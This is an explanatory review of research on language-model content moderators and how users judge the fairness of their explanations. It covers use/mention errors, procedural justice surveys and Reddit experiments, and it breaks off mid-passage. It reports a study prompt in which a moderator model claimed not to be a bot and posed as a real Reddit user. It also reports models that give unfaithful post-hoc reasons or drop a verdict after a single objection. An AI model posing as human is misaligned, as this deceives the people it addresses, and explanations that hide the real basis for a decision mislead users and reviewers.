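# How users react to language model moderators that explain their decisions

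## What happens when a language model moderates and gives reasons

In content moderation, an online platform checks posts against its rules and removes, hides or labels the ones that break them. For about a decade, the larger platforms have done part of this work with classifiers, programs that give a post only a score or a category. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also sort posts by a written rule, and they can give the author an explanation specific to the post and answer questions about it. Since 2023, researchers have studied how people react to these explanations and whether a fluent one makes even a wrong decision seem fair.

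In a hypothetical case, a woman writes on a social network that a man on the bus called her neighbour a slur that morning. She spells out the slur and adds that nobody should have to hear it on the way to work. The platform's hate speech rule allows people to quote a slur in order to condemn it, but a language model labels the post hate speech. The platform removes it and sends her this notice: "Your post contains a slur for people of your neighbour's ethnicity. Our hate speech rule bars language that demeans people for their ethnic origin. Because this word demeans everyone who shares your neighbour's background, we have removed the post." The notice is polite, specific and almost entirely accurate, but it leaves out the exception for quotation, which decides the case.

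The woman is the *affected user*, the person whose post or account the platform acted on. A friend who comes across the removal is a *bystander*, someone who sees a moderation decision about another person's post. If she appeals, a *reviewer*, an employee who decides whether the post breaks the rule, may read the model's reasons for help. Each of them reads the same three sentences with different knowledge and needs. The woman knows what she meant and has lost something. The friend has lost nothing and may have only the notice to go by. The reviewer needs to catch the model's mistakes, and a persuasive explanation can make that harder. A result from one kind of reader therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

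### From post to notice

The process usually starts when another user reports the post or an automatic filter flags it. Software then assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from the rule, the post and some instructions about the form of the answer. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, discuss this arrangement under the name "policy-as-prompt". It is appealing because a platform can change its moderation by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. They also point out that instructions from the company that built the model take precedence over the platform's rule. The model cannot weigh anything the prompt omits, so if the software passes on the woman's post without the rule's exception, the model has to guess at it.

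The model first returns a verdict. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models with a prompt requiring a label ("hateful" or "non-hateful"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. A platform's software can then remove the post at once or, if the confidence is low, send it to a person. That routing helps only if errors come with low confidence. For one of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 84% of the errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or higher, so few of them would have reached a person. Finally, the platform issues a notice, which may reproduce the model's reason, rewrite it, or replace it with standard text.

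### Deciding, explaining and conversing

A model can decide whether a post breaks the rules, explain a decision that a person or another program made, or discuss the decision with the user over several messages, which is called conversational moderation. For example, a user might reply that she was quoting someone, and the model would answer. Her reply can change the outcome only if that model has the power to restore the post. One model may do all three jobs, but a platform can also let people decide and models explain, or let a model decide and send everyone the same form letter. The division matters for procedural justice, meaning the fairness of how a decision is made, because people may accept a model in one job and resent it in another.

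Among publicly known efforts, the one at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the furthest along. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement in the next few years. It also launched a support assistant that helps users see why their content was removed and how to appeal. Most people who gave feedback reported a good experience, but the assistant also resets passwords, so their feedback is weak evidence about how it handles removals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company switches to AI-first enforcement only where a system has consistently outperformed the existing one, and that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial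 Times, language models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta expects them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

How well this works is in dispute. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both accounts may be true, since average performance across all violations can improve while performance on rare, awkward cases such as quoted slurs gets worse. Even a low error rate can mean many mistakes at this scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at under 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter, but people posted hundreds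 of billions of items, so there could have been hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

Other platforms are moving the same way. Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule, and the community's volunteer moderators choose whether the tool flags such posts or removes them. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026 (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). TikTok said in 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems, though these may not all be language models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, lists better explanations to users among the possible benefits of the change. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how platforms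 should be more open with users about such enforcement.

### Three ways to produce the reasons

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it, so it matters whether the reasons come before or after the verdict.

If the platform tells the model to reason through the case before giving a label, the reasoning can affect the outcome. Once the model has written that the woman is quoting the man on the bus, that sentence is part of the input it uses to produce the label. The reasoning may still omit the deciding factor, which would make it less faithful, meaning less accurate about what produced the decision. If the platform condenses a page of reasoning into three sentences for the user, the summary can also leave out that she was quoting him.

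The model can also give the label first and then the reasons, which is a post-hoc explanation, written to justify a decision already made. These reasons may well match what mattered in the decision, since the same model is working from the same post and rule. But the label is now part of the model's input, and the written reasons cannot have changed it. Wang and Song's prompt lists the label before the reason. The models may still have reasoned before choosing a label, because many recent models do so out of sight before writing anything visible, and Wang and Song left that setting at each provider's default.

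In the third arrangement, a second model writes the explanation. It receives the post, the rule and the verdict, but not the computation behind the verdict. Sometimes this is necessary because the moderator doesn't give reasons. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight language models, four of them built for moderation, and three of those four produce no prose. Llama Guard 3 returns a flag and a hazard category, ShieldGemma returns a probability, and WildGuard returns a set of yes-or-no answers. Human moderators also sometimes remove a post without leaving a note. A second model that receives the woman's post with the verdict "hate speech" will probably cite the slur, since nothing else in the post fits the verdict.

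An early study suggests that a language model can easily explain rule violations, even ones it would fail to detect. *LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, as a moderator for nine Reddit communities. Given a community's rules and a post, the model typically answered under two headings, "Judgment" and then "Justification", and the researchers could ask follow-up questions. The model approved 92.3% of the 600 posts that kept the rules and caught only 43.1% of the 144 that broke them. (Reddit does not release removed posts, so the researchers wrote three quarters of the violations themselves or had ChatGPT draft them.) But when the researchers told the model that a post broke a particular rule, it consistently found the offending passage and explained what was wrong with it.

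The model also changed its verdict in the other direction. It had flagged a pun about working eight hours "gay" instead of straight as an attack on a sexual orientation, but withdrew the judgment when the researchers, acting as moderators, objected that the joke discriminated against nobody. This is a single exchange, and the accuracy figures are out of date, but models probably haven't become worse at explaining a verdict on request. However, the researchers tested this ability only on correct verdicts, not on false ones like the one the woman on the bus received.

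Better instructions do not necessarily make a model's decisions match its reasons. When Chance and Chang added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs to the prompt, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions. A platform that edits its prompt and then reads the new explanations could easily conclude that its moderation had improved, even if its decisions had changed little.

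### The form letter as a comparison

So far, most users who lose a post have received a template, a fixed text that names a rule or a penalty and often links to the full policy. X, for example, publishes a list of its standard notices, including one for an account that stays locked until its owner removes a post. Templates vary in detail. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* describes how the company, after criticism from the Oversight Board, began to give more detail to users whose content it restricts because a government reported a breach of local law. EU law requires platforms to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content, but a template still leaves the user to work out which words led to the restriction.

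A tailored explanation, with reasons that refer to the particular post, saves her that work. It also makes more claims that could be wrong, and it can hide uneven treatment. Wang and Song gave their four models the same sentences, changing only the group that each sentence attacked. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Among 30 hateful sentences that it missed when they were about women but caught when they were about other groups, 22 showed this kind of shift in the stated reason. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own. The inconsistency is visible only when someone compares the two, and an affected user sees only one.

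### When a decision counts as correct

A *correct decision* is one that applies the platform's rule the same way as a stated reference, such as an expert panel or a majority of annotators (people who label posts for research). The woman's case is easy by that standard because the rule allows quotation. It would be harder if she had used the word warmly about herself and her friends, as members of some groups do with slurs they have reclaimed.

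*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked people who belong to the groups concerned to judge 300 such posts, covering three slurs. At least five annotators labelled each post, and the dataset includes all their answers. They judged the kind of reclamation by assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often cannot check. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, and people who agree on how a slur is used can disagree on that. Chance and Chang had to merge these answers into a single label to score the systems. They found that no system agreed reliably with the community, and that all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Some of that failure comes from the models and some from assuming that each post has one right label.

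Models can also misjudge what a rule covers. In Wang and Song's tests, all four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, 24 of which were abuse such as "You are human garbage". Their benchmark labels these as not hateful because they don't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. On a platform that also bans harassment, a model that removed such a post as hate speech would make the right decision but give the user the wrong reason.

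### Mistaking condemnation for use

The mistake in the woman's case was to confuse using a word with mentioning it, a distinction from the philosophy of language. People *use* a word when they mean it, and *mention* it when they talk about it or report that someone said it. Posts that answer hate, often called counterspeech, contain many mentions. According to Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić said at a Stanford conference in September 2025 that language models, including the newest commercial ones, typically fail to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15 to 20% of cases.

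A platform would not remove every post in which a model mistakes mention for use. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 made this mistake in 20% of the counterspeech against hate, but flagged only 8.9% when asked simply whether the text was hate speech. The mistake did make a wrong flag more likely. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had misread and 4.5% of the others. Quotation marks should make a mention easier to recognize, yet GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of the replies to hate that contained them (about two of seven) and 7% of the rest (about six of 83). Such small counts are at most weak evidence, although misinformation showed the same pattern.

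The newest figures, from September 2026, are no better for at least one model. Wang and Song report that MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, or 15.6%, on a benchmark where its overall accuracy was above 95%. The 2024 study had attributed such errors to a failure to notice that the writer was quoting. In its reasons, however, this model identified the quotation and condemned the post anyway, in one case because the text "repeats a derogatory phrase". It was applying a stricter rule than the benchmark's, so a notice based on its reasons could include the fact that the woman was quoting the man on the bus and still uphold the removal.

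Prompting can reduce the error. When Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason before giving a verdict, the share of counterspeech it flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to about 1.6%. Its detection of real hate speech also fell, from 80% to 77.6%. Detection could fall further elsewhere, because people also quote hateful things with approval. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), quotations and news reports made up a quarter of the posts that models misjudged and most of the antisemitic posts that they missed.

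## What makes a moderation decision seem fair

The woman from the bus could object that her post should have stayed up, that nobody asked her what she meant, that the notice should have mentioned the exception for quotation, or that the platform spoke to her as if she were a bigot. These are complaints about the outcome, the procedure, the information and the respect shown to her. Psychologists who study fairness at work measure the four separately, because an employee can accept one and resent another. Much of the moderation research borrows from a 2001 questionnaire by the organizational psychologist Jason Colquitt, which has separate questions for each.

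The questions are usually statements that people agree or disagree with on a five- or seven-point scale. The examples below come from *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed bystanders in three countries, and *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules.

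| What people judge | Typical statement | How the woman might rate her notice |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "I think it was fair to remove the post." (Gonçalves and colleagues) | Low, because she was condemning the slur |
| Procedure | "Twitter gave me an opportunity to provide my point of view." (Katsaros and colleagues) | Low, because nobody asked |
| Information | "Twitter clearly explained why my Tweet wasn't allowed." (Katsaros and colleagues) | High, until she learns about the exception |
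| Respect | "Twitter treated me with respect." (Katsaros and colleagues) | Fairly high, because the wording is polite |

Her friend, who has seen only the notice, might rate all four high. The ratings can also diverge the other way. A man who did insult his neighbour and gets a form letter with a link to the rules may agree that the removal was fair but complain that nobody told him which sentence was the problem.

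Not every study separates the fairness of the outcome from the fairness of the procedure. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) asked users whether they agreed with a single statement, "I think that the removal was fair". A user could disagree because of the outcome or because of the procedure, and the answer wouldn't show which.

### Why giving reasons should help

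The usual argument for explaining decisions comes from research on courts and the police. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, and others found that people judge a procedure separately from its result, and that they accept an unwelcome result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. According to this work, people look for a chance to be heard, neutrality, respect, and signs that the authority means well. Tyler calls all of this procedural justice, a term that covers most of what Colquitt's questionnaire divides into procedure, information and respect.

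Giving reasons can help with most of these. If a platform ties its decision to a written rule, users have some evidence that it would treat other people the same way. Explaining the decision suggests that the platform thinks they deserve an answer, and describing what the moderator considered lets them judge whether it was trying to be fair. A one-way notice can't let users tell their side, but a moderator that converses with them might.

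In the late 1980s, the management researchers Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro studied justifications, partly with job applicants. People thought a procedure was fairer when the decision-maker gave a reason that seemed adequate, and this effect was separate from that of having had a say. Giving a reason is therefore risky, because the reader can dispute it. If the woman knows that the rule allows quotation, a three-sentence explanation that omits the exception may annoy her more than a form letter would.

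It is less clear that this works when the authority is software. Tyler argues that fair treatment matters because it shows people that they belong to a group and have standing in it. As Katsaros and colleagues point out, courtesy from an outsider doesn't show this, and people dealing with outsiders tend to care more about the outcome. Users could easily see a language model as an outsider. In a review of the research, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler are more hopeful, arguing that platforms can build a hearing, an explanation and respectful treatment into algorithmic moderation, provided they understand how users see algorithms.

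The Twitter survey gives the theory some support among affected users. Twitter invited people in mainly English-speaking countries who, in the previous 30 days, had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or the promotion of suicide and self-harm. Of those who saw the invitation, 5.6% (10,487 people) started the survey. The researchers combined seven statements about the procedure into one score. This score was more strongly associated with overall fairness than agreement with Twitter's decision was (0.52 against 0.35, on a standardized scale where 0 means no relationship).

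Of the individual statements, being treated with respect correlated most strongly with overall fairness (0.64), followed by understanding the reason (0.61). The statement that Twitter had clearly explained its decision had a lower correlation (0.52), which makes sense, since users may not understand the explanation they get. Having a chance to give one's point of view came last (0.42), behind feeling that Twitter had considered it (0.55). The result for respect surprised the researchers, because nobody at Twitter had spoken to these people. They suggest that the silence may have felt disrespectful.

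These numbers probably overstate how much procedure matters. The survey measured overall fairness with a statement about whether "the process" was fair, so answers to it were likely to track the procedural questions more closely than agreement with the decision. Someone who is furious about losing a tweet may also rate Twitter poorly on everything, including courtesy. The survey can't show that a better explanation would have changed anyone's mind.

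### What stock explanations did

Most of the research on removal explanations concerns form letters, or short notes that moderators typed themselves.

Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users soon after their posts were removed. Their program picked recent posts from random communities, waited three hours for moderators to act, and then wrote to the users whose posts had been removed. About 8% replied, which left 907 usable responses, mostly from young men. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. The 40% who said they had received an explanation rated the removal as fairer (a standardized association of 0.38) and were slightly more willing to post in the community again (0.09).

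This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Reddit did not automatically notify people of removals at the time, and 42% of the respondents learned of theirs from the survey invitation, so few of them could have read an explanation beforehand. The group without explanations therefore included many people who had only just learned of the removal. The analysis adjusted for age, education, gender and history on Reddit, but not for this difference. Moderators may also explain the easy cases and skip the awkward ones. Since the researchers could not judge whether each removal followed the community's rules, the survey can't separate the effect of explaining a correct decision from that of explaining a wrong one.

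Among people who got an explanation, those who learned something new from it thought the removal was fairer. Whether they believed a person or a bot had sent it made no difference. Jhaver and colleagues suspect this is because people and bots often send the same general text. If so, the result is a poor guide to how people would react to a tailored explanation from a machine.

The researchers report in the survey's abstract that users who read the guidelines are more likely to find a removal fair, but their regression shows the opposite. The more firmly people said they had read the rules before posting, the less fair they found the removal (−0.31). People who thought the rules were clear did find it fairer (0.17). The most likely explanation is that people who check the rules first believe their posts follow them. Some respondents made this complaint about their own removals, and the woman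 from the bus could make it too if she had looked up the exception before spelling out the slur.

In a companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) linked removal explanations to users' later submissions and removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations went on to have fewer posts removed, and again it made no difference whether a person or a program gave the explanation. The UF Warrington College of Business reports that in a later study of about 10,000 Reddit users, removals were followed by fewer violations, especially when the user got an explanation. People may also learn from explanations given to others. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) found that bystanders who came across removal explanations in two large Reddit communities then posted more than similar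 users who hadn't. These findings don't show whether users thought the removals were fair.

The two experiments from this period did ask for opinions, but from bystanders. Gonçalves and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a message that the platform had removed it. The message identified the moderator as either a human employee (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm called ModerHate. It also included either just a statement that the post broke the platform's rules, a working link to those rules, or the specific reason, given only as "profanity" or "hate speech".

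When the moderator was an algorithm, adding the link lowered ratings of outcome fairness by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.26, compared with only stating that the post broke the rules. The link did not lower outcome fairness when the moderator was human. Perhaps people read a link from a machine as a refusal to answer, although the experiment did not test why. The result suggests that form letters that include such a link may make an algorithm's decisions seem less fair.

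Naming the reason helped less than the researchers had predicted. It made the algorithm's decision seem more transparent, by 0.41 points, but no fairer in either outcome or procedure. People rated the removal of hate speech 0.92 points higher on outcome fairness than the removal of profanity, so their view of the post mattered far more than the platform's explanation. The explanation may have had little effect because both posts were blatant and both decisions correct, which left little to explain. It was also only a one-word category, not a tailored explanation, and Gonçalves and colleagues warn against assuming that affected users would react as bystanders did.

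The experiment found no evidence that people distrust a decision simply because an algorithm made it. When the message gave no further information, participants rated the algorithm's removals as more transparent than the human's (4.90 against 4.66). When the message named a reason, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.26 for the algorithm and 5.33 for the human.

Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, tested a third kind of moderator, a human and an AI deciding together. Their 478 participants judged the removal of hate speech, with or without an explanation. Overall, trust and acceptance were about the same regardless of who made the decision. With an explanation, people trusted the joint decision more than the human's alone, and were more willing to accept it as a result. But this held only for hate speech against Muslims, not against gay people. There is no obvious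 reason for the difference, so the effect could easily be chance. The experiment also measured trust and acceptance rather than perceived fairness, and people may accept a decision they think is unfair because contesting it takes too much effort.

### Showing the evidence

Explanations can do more than name a rule. Computer scientists have spent years developing methods, known as explainable AI, for making automated decisions understandable. Online games are a good place to try these methods because moderators there ban players for abusive chat, and players often find the bans opaque. In *Transparency, Fairness, and Coping*, Ma, Li and Kou (2023) surveyed 291 players about punishments and found that explanations were correlated with higher perceived transparency and fairness. This correlation does not show that the explanations caused those perceptions.

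Holland, Sparrow and Smith (2025), in *Explaining Toxicity in Multiplayer Games*, planned an experiment to find out which kind of explanation works. Their starting point was what the game League of Legends already does, which is to show the player the lines of chat that led to the penalty. They proposed two alternatives:

- A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have had to be different. In a game it is the player's own line, edited until the system no longer finds it abusive. For the woman from the bus, it might be her post with the slur replaced by "a slur".
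- An *attribution explanation* highlights each word according to how much it contributed to the verdict. In her post, the slur would presumably light up.

The planned study would also vary the delivery. A player might get a fixed notice, a language model that answers questions about the decision, or a tool for typing in other sentences to see how the system would classify them. Adult players would each read several versions of fictional notices, rate the fairness of each version, and comment in their own words.

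The experiment published in *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanations of an automated temporary ban. The explainable-AI methods brought only minor benefits over the best explanation already in use. Players thought the ban was fairer, and felt better about it, when the explanation included supporting evidence. In their comments, they expressed competing ideas about what moderation and explanations are for, so no single notice is likely to satisfy everyone.

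This is better evidence about explanations than the surveys, because the researchers controlled what people read. But participants were judging a ban in an experiment, which is easier to be calm about than losing an account you play on every night. If the result carries over to social media, much of the benefit of a tailored explanation may come from pointing to the offending words, which a far simpler program than a language model can do.

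It also means that evidence can make a case look stronger than it is. The notice about the slur points to a word that is in the post. A chat log or a highlighted word would do the same, but neither would show that the woman was quoting somebody. A language model can mention the quotation. The ban experiment was not designed to test whether reasons that look convincing also make wrong decisions seem fair.

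### What users do after a removal

The largest recent study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined how 9.3 million Reddit users behaved after receiving moderation messages. It covered 11.8 million messages sent between 2021 and 2025, but did not collect users' opinions.

They gave each user a score between 0 and 1 for *self-censorship*, meaning a sharp fall in posting. It starts from

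x = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1)),

where the extra 1 stands for the removed post, and converts the result into a probability:

self-censorship = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (x + 1.846))).

A user whose posting falls by about 84% scores 0.5. Someone who posts exactly as much as before still scores about 0.07, so small averages on this measure don't mean much. A second score, *resistance*, stays close to 0 unless moderators go on to remove about half of what the user posts. *Compliance* combines the two:

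compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance).

A compliant user keeps posting without continuing to have posts removed. The woman from the bus counts as compliant if she carries on posting about her commute, even if the notice outrages her.

Users complied most after messages from bots. Average compliance was 0.045 higher than after messages from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after messages from a moderation team's shared account. Users also went quiet least often after messages from bots and most often after messages from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot seems impersonal and bound by rules, so its message feels less like a judgment of the user. They also suggest that a team account is neither clearly human nor clearly a machine, and makes an appeal seem hopeless. These are reasonable guesses, but the study didn't measure either feeling.

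The bots also had an easier job. About 55% of their messages concerned the user's account, for example because it was too new or had too little karma (Reddit's score for past contributions), compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. A newcomer who has to wait a week before posting hasn't been accused of anything and has little reason to resent the decision. The mix of violations can't be the whole explanation, because the bots' advantage remained when Zhou and colleagues compared senders within each type of violation, and it was even larger for harmful or illegal content. But within each type, bots probably handle the clear cases, such as a banned word, and leave the disputable ones to people. The bots were also mostly simple programs sending prepared text, and the researchers identified them by usernames containing "bot" or "auto".

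The study's findings about wording bear more directly on language models. The researchers used software to count different kinds of words, then combined the counts into broader features of style. Messages that included causal reasoning were associated with less resistance, as were warm or positively phrased ones. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and this association was over four times as strong for harmful content or poor-quality posts as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues' abstract lists elaborate explanations among what reduces resistance in routine cases, but in their results, length was associated with more resistance even in those cases.

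Language models readily produce both causal reasons and long explanations, so these findings have opposite implications for moderation by language models. Reasons may help when the user can act on them. Connecting words that mark logical steps were associated with less resistance after formatting mistakes, which users can fix, and with more after account problems, which they often can't. But of the 480 combinations of style and circumstance the researchers tested, only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Most users in every group also showed practically no resistance, so all of these patterns come from a minority.

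The main limitation of the Reddit data is that nobody assigned the messages at random. A moderator may write a longer message because a user has a record of arguing, so a link between long messages and arguments wouldn't show that the messages caused the arguments. To separate the two, a platform would have to choose at random who gets the long version. The Reddit data can still test sweeping claims against the behavior of people who actually lost posts. For instance, they make it hard to maintain that users will stop posting unless a human signs the notice, though they can't show that a user would have stayed if a bot had written to her instead.

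People's later behaviour is also a poor guide to how fair a decision seemed to them. Unusually, Katsaros and colleagues measured both in the Twitter survey, because they could see who broke the rules again in the following 90 days. About 22% did. People who had felt fairly treated were less likely to reoffend, but the association was only −0.05, and the whole model, including people's earlier violations, explained 3% of the variation. A platform that judged its notices only by how many people reoffend could make them seem much fairer and hardly see a change in its figures.

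## How removed users respond to a moderator that talks with them

The woman from the bus can't reply to the notice she received. In conversational moderation, she could object and get an answer. *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of moderation as a way to guide a "problematic user" towards a more constructive discussion. That description leaves out people like the woman, who would need to guide the moderator.

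Human moderators rarely have time for conversations with removed users, and many find them draining. A language model can hold thousands at once. It can tell a user which sentence led to the removal and respond if she objects that the rule has an exception. Many users would have questions. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports that 37% of Reddit users in a survey by Jhaver and colleagues did not understand why their post was removed.

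People are used to getting explanations through conversation, and Holland and colleagues note that chatbots that explain a program's output have shown promise in fields such as medical diagnosis. They treat it as an open question whether this benefit carries over to moderation, because a user who has just lost a post and the platform that removed it often want different things, whereas a diagnostic program serves the doctor's goals.

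### Being heard and changing the outcome

Suppose the woman explains that she was quoting the man, and the model replies that it understands her frustration but the post will stay down. She was able to explain herself, but her explanation didn't affect the decision. Researchers who study disputes call influence over what the decision-maker hears *process control*, and influence over the verdict *decision control*. A chatbot can easily offer users process control without decision control.

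What the woman gets from the conversation depends on whether the chatbot can restore her post, pass her argument to an employee who can, or only explain the decision. The conversation could read much the same in all three cases, so she may not know whether arguing is worth her time. A chatbot that can only explain gives her a chance to speak, but in the Twitter survey that mattered less than the feeling that Twitter had listened.

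If a moderator model can change the outcome and gives way easily, the users who argue best will get their posts back, whether or not they are right. In the LLM-Mod tests, GPT-3.5 withdrew a verdict after a single objection.

There is some evidence that people trust an automated moderator more when they can influence it. *When AI moderates online content*, a 2022 experiment with 676 participants, tested the effect of letting people help classify hate speech and expressions of suicidal thoughts. Participants who could add their own terms to the AI's word list trusted it as much as a human editor, according to Penn State. But suggesting words for a list is very different from disputing the removal of your own post, and the participants had no posts at stake.

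### A model as judge and as guide

Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School, who led the Twitter survey, has studied how people react to language models used for different jobs. The agenda of the Trust & Safety Research Conference (2025) lists his seven-minute talk at Stanford in September on the "trust deficit" in AI moderation. The information here about the study comes from Bernard's report on the conference.

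Participants played the role of users whose post had been removed. In some cases a language model had made the decision, and in others they could use several kinds of AI helper. Participants rated models below humans as decision-makers, but helpers that explained the decision and advised on the platform's policies and procedures built trust.

This is the most direct evidence that people may welcome a model in one job and resent it in another, but it is limited. Bernard gives no sample size, ratings or wording, so the effect could be large or barely noticeable. The helpers may have built trust only because some help is better than none, in which case a good help page might have done the same. The participants also hadn't lost anything, unlike removed users.

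The evidence for this deficit is mixed. Katsaros based the idea on several studies published since 2022, in which people found automated moderation less trustworthy than human moderation, though not all of the systems were language models. In experiments by Gonçalves and colleagues and by Wang and Kim, bystanders showed no general preference for a human moderator. People may mind automated moderation more when they imagine being moderated themselves, which neither experiment asked them to do.

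Platforms such as Meta are also beginning to use models both to judge users and to explain decisions to them. If people distrust a model that judges them and like a model that explains, it isn't clear how they will feel about a company that uses models for both. A user might see the model that explains as an ally, or as a way for the company to defend its decisions.

### Arguing with a moderator in a role-play

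Cho and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of language models as conversational moderators. They started with comments that Reddit had marked as controversial in four large communities for news, technology and science. They kept threads in which at least two people were arguing, used GPT-4 to check that the threads were contentious, and picked 20 by hand from a random sample.

Each participant read one of these threads and played the person who had written the last heated comment. A moderator bot replied to that comment, the participant answered in character, and they continued until each had written three messages. The instructions encouraged participants to be obscene if their character was. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 ("Not at all") to 4 ("Very") how specific and how fair the moderator had been, and how much more cooperative and more respectful it had made them.

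There were five moderators:

- *Cosmo-XL* was a dialogue model that its developers had trained to encourage considerate behaviour.
- *Canary + Cosmo-XL* was the same model with a second one supplying it with social rules of thumb.
- *GPT-Baseline* was GPT-4 with a short instruction to moderate the conversation and make it more civil.
- *GPT-NVC* was GPT-4 with an instruction to use nonviolent communication, a technique that relies on listening and empathy.
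- *GPT-Socratic* was GPT-4 with an instruction to acknowledge people's frustration, raise counterarguments, and suggest specific ways to make their point better.

The three versions of GPT-4 scored clearly higher than the two dialogue models on all four questions. GPT-Socratic scored highest on each, and its lead was statistically significant against every other model in specificity and fairness, but not in making people cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues conclude that a well-instructed model can give specific and fair feedback but struggles to change how people behave.

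Each moderator received about 36 ratings on average, enough to detect only large differences. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average for each moderator would have a standard error of 1.2 ÷ √36 = 0.2. Two moderators would then have to differ by about 0.55 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. The real precision is probably lower, because the same 28 people supplied all the ratings and each could take part up to 50 times. The study can therefore show that GPT-4 was better than an older dialogue model at this task, but not whether Socratic questions make people more cooperative than a plain instruction to moderate.

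In the study, GPT-Socratic's prompt said that it was not a bot and should write like a real Reddit user. Participants knew only that the moderator might be a bot or a human. The high fairness ratings therefore went to a moderator that was imitating a person, and people might give lower ratings to one that introduces itself as an AI.

Other participants then read the finished conversations and answered the same questions about the person in the role-play. These observers gave the GPT-4 moderators scores similar to those from the people in the role-play for being specific and fair, but significantly lower scores for making the user cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that the moderators influenced people in ways that didn't show in their messages, and that observers are therefore poor judges of how well a moderator works. But the people in the role-play had just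 spent three rounds with a patient moderator and may have politely overstated its effect, so the observers may have been right to see little change.

Cho and colleagues argue that people playing a part can show how affected users would react. They cite the use of role-play in teaching social and professional skills, and two famous psychology experiments: the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and Stanley Milgram's, in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger electric shocks. Neither experiment supports their argument much, because later researchers have seriously disputed the conclusions of the first, and Milgram's participants weren't role-playing, since they thought the shocks were real.

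The ratings call for some caution because participants reported more change in their own behaviour when they liked the character they were playing (a correlation of 0.37 for both cooperation and respect). The researchers had expected the reverse, that people would defend a likeable character more stubbornly. This effect shouldn't apply to real users, who aren't playing a character. Liking the character had almost no correlation with ratings of fairness and specificity, so those ratings are more useful. But no participant had lost a post, and a moderator that only offers advice has less to justify than one that has removed a post.

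### Talking to people who had lost a comment

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested conversational moderation with the help of volunteer moderators from seven Reddit communities, including r/aww, which is for cute pictures, and r/india. Users were eligible if one of these communities had removed a comment of theirs and Perspective, Google's program for scoring abusive language, also rated that comment as toxic. Between August 2023 and April 2024, a bot invited 7,393 people to take part in unpaid research on chatbots, and 893 (12%) agreed.

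The researchers randomly assigned 340 of the 893 users to a control group that had no conversation. The other 553 received an opening message from one of five chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users and chatbots each sent a median of three messages per chat.

Three of the chatbots talked about the removed comment. One tried to explain why it was inappropriate, one told stories about the harm such comments cause, and one appealed to the community's norms and rules. In many of these conversations, users became defensive and found the bots condescending, particularly when the bots told stories or cited norms. One user asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

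Foote and colleagues then recruited new participants for two more chatbots, with instructions to be casual, avoid judging, and talk about behaviour online in general. The two sets of conversations turned out very differently:

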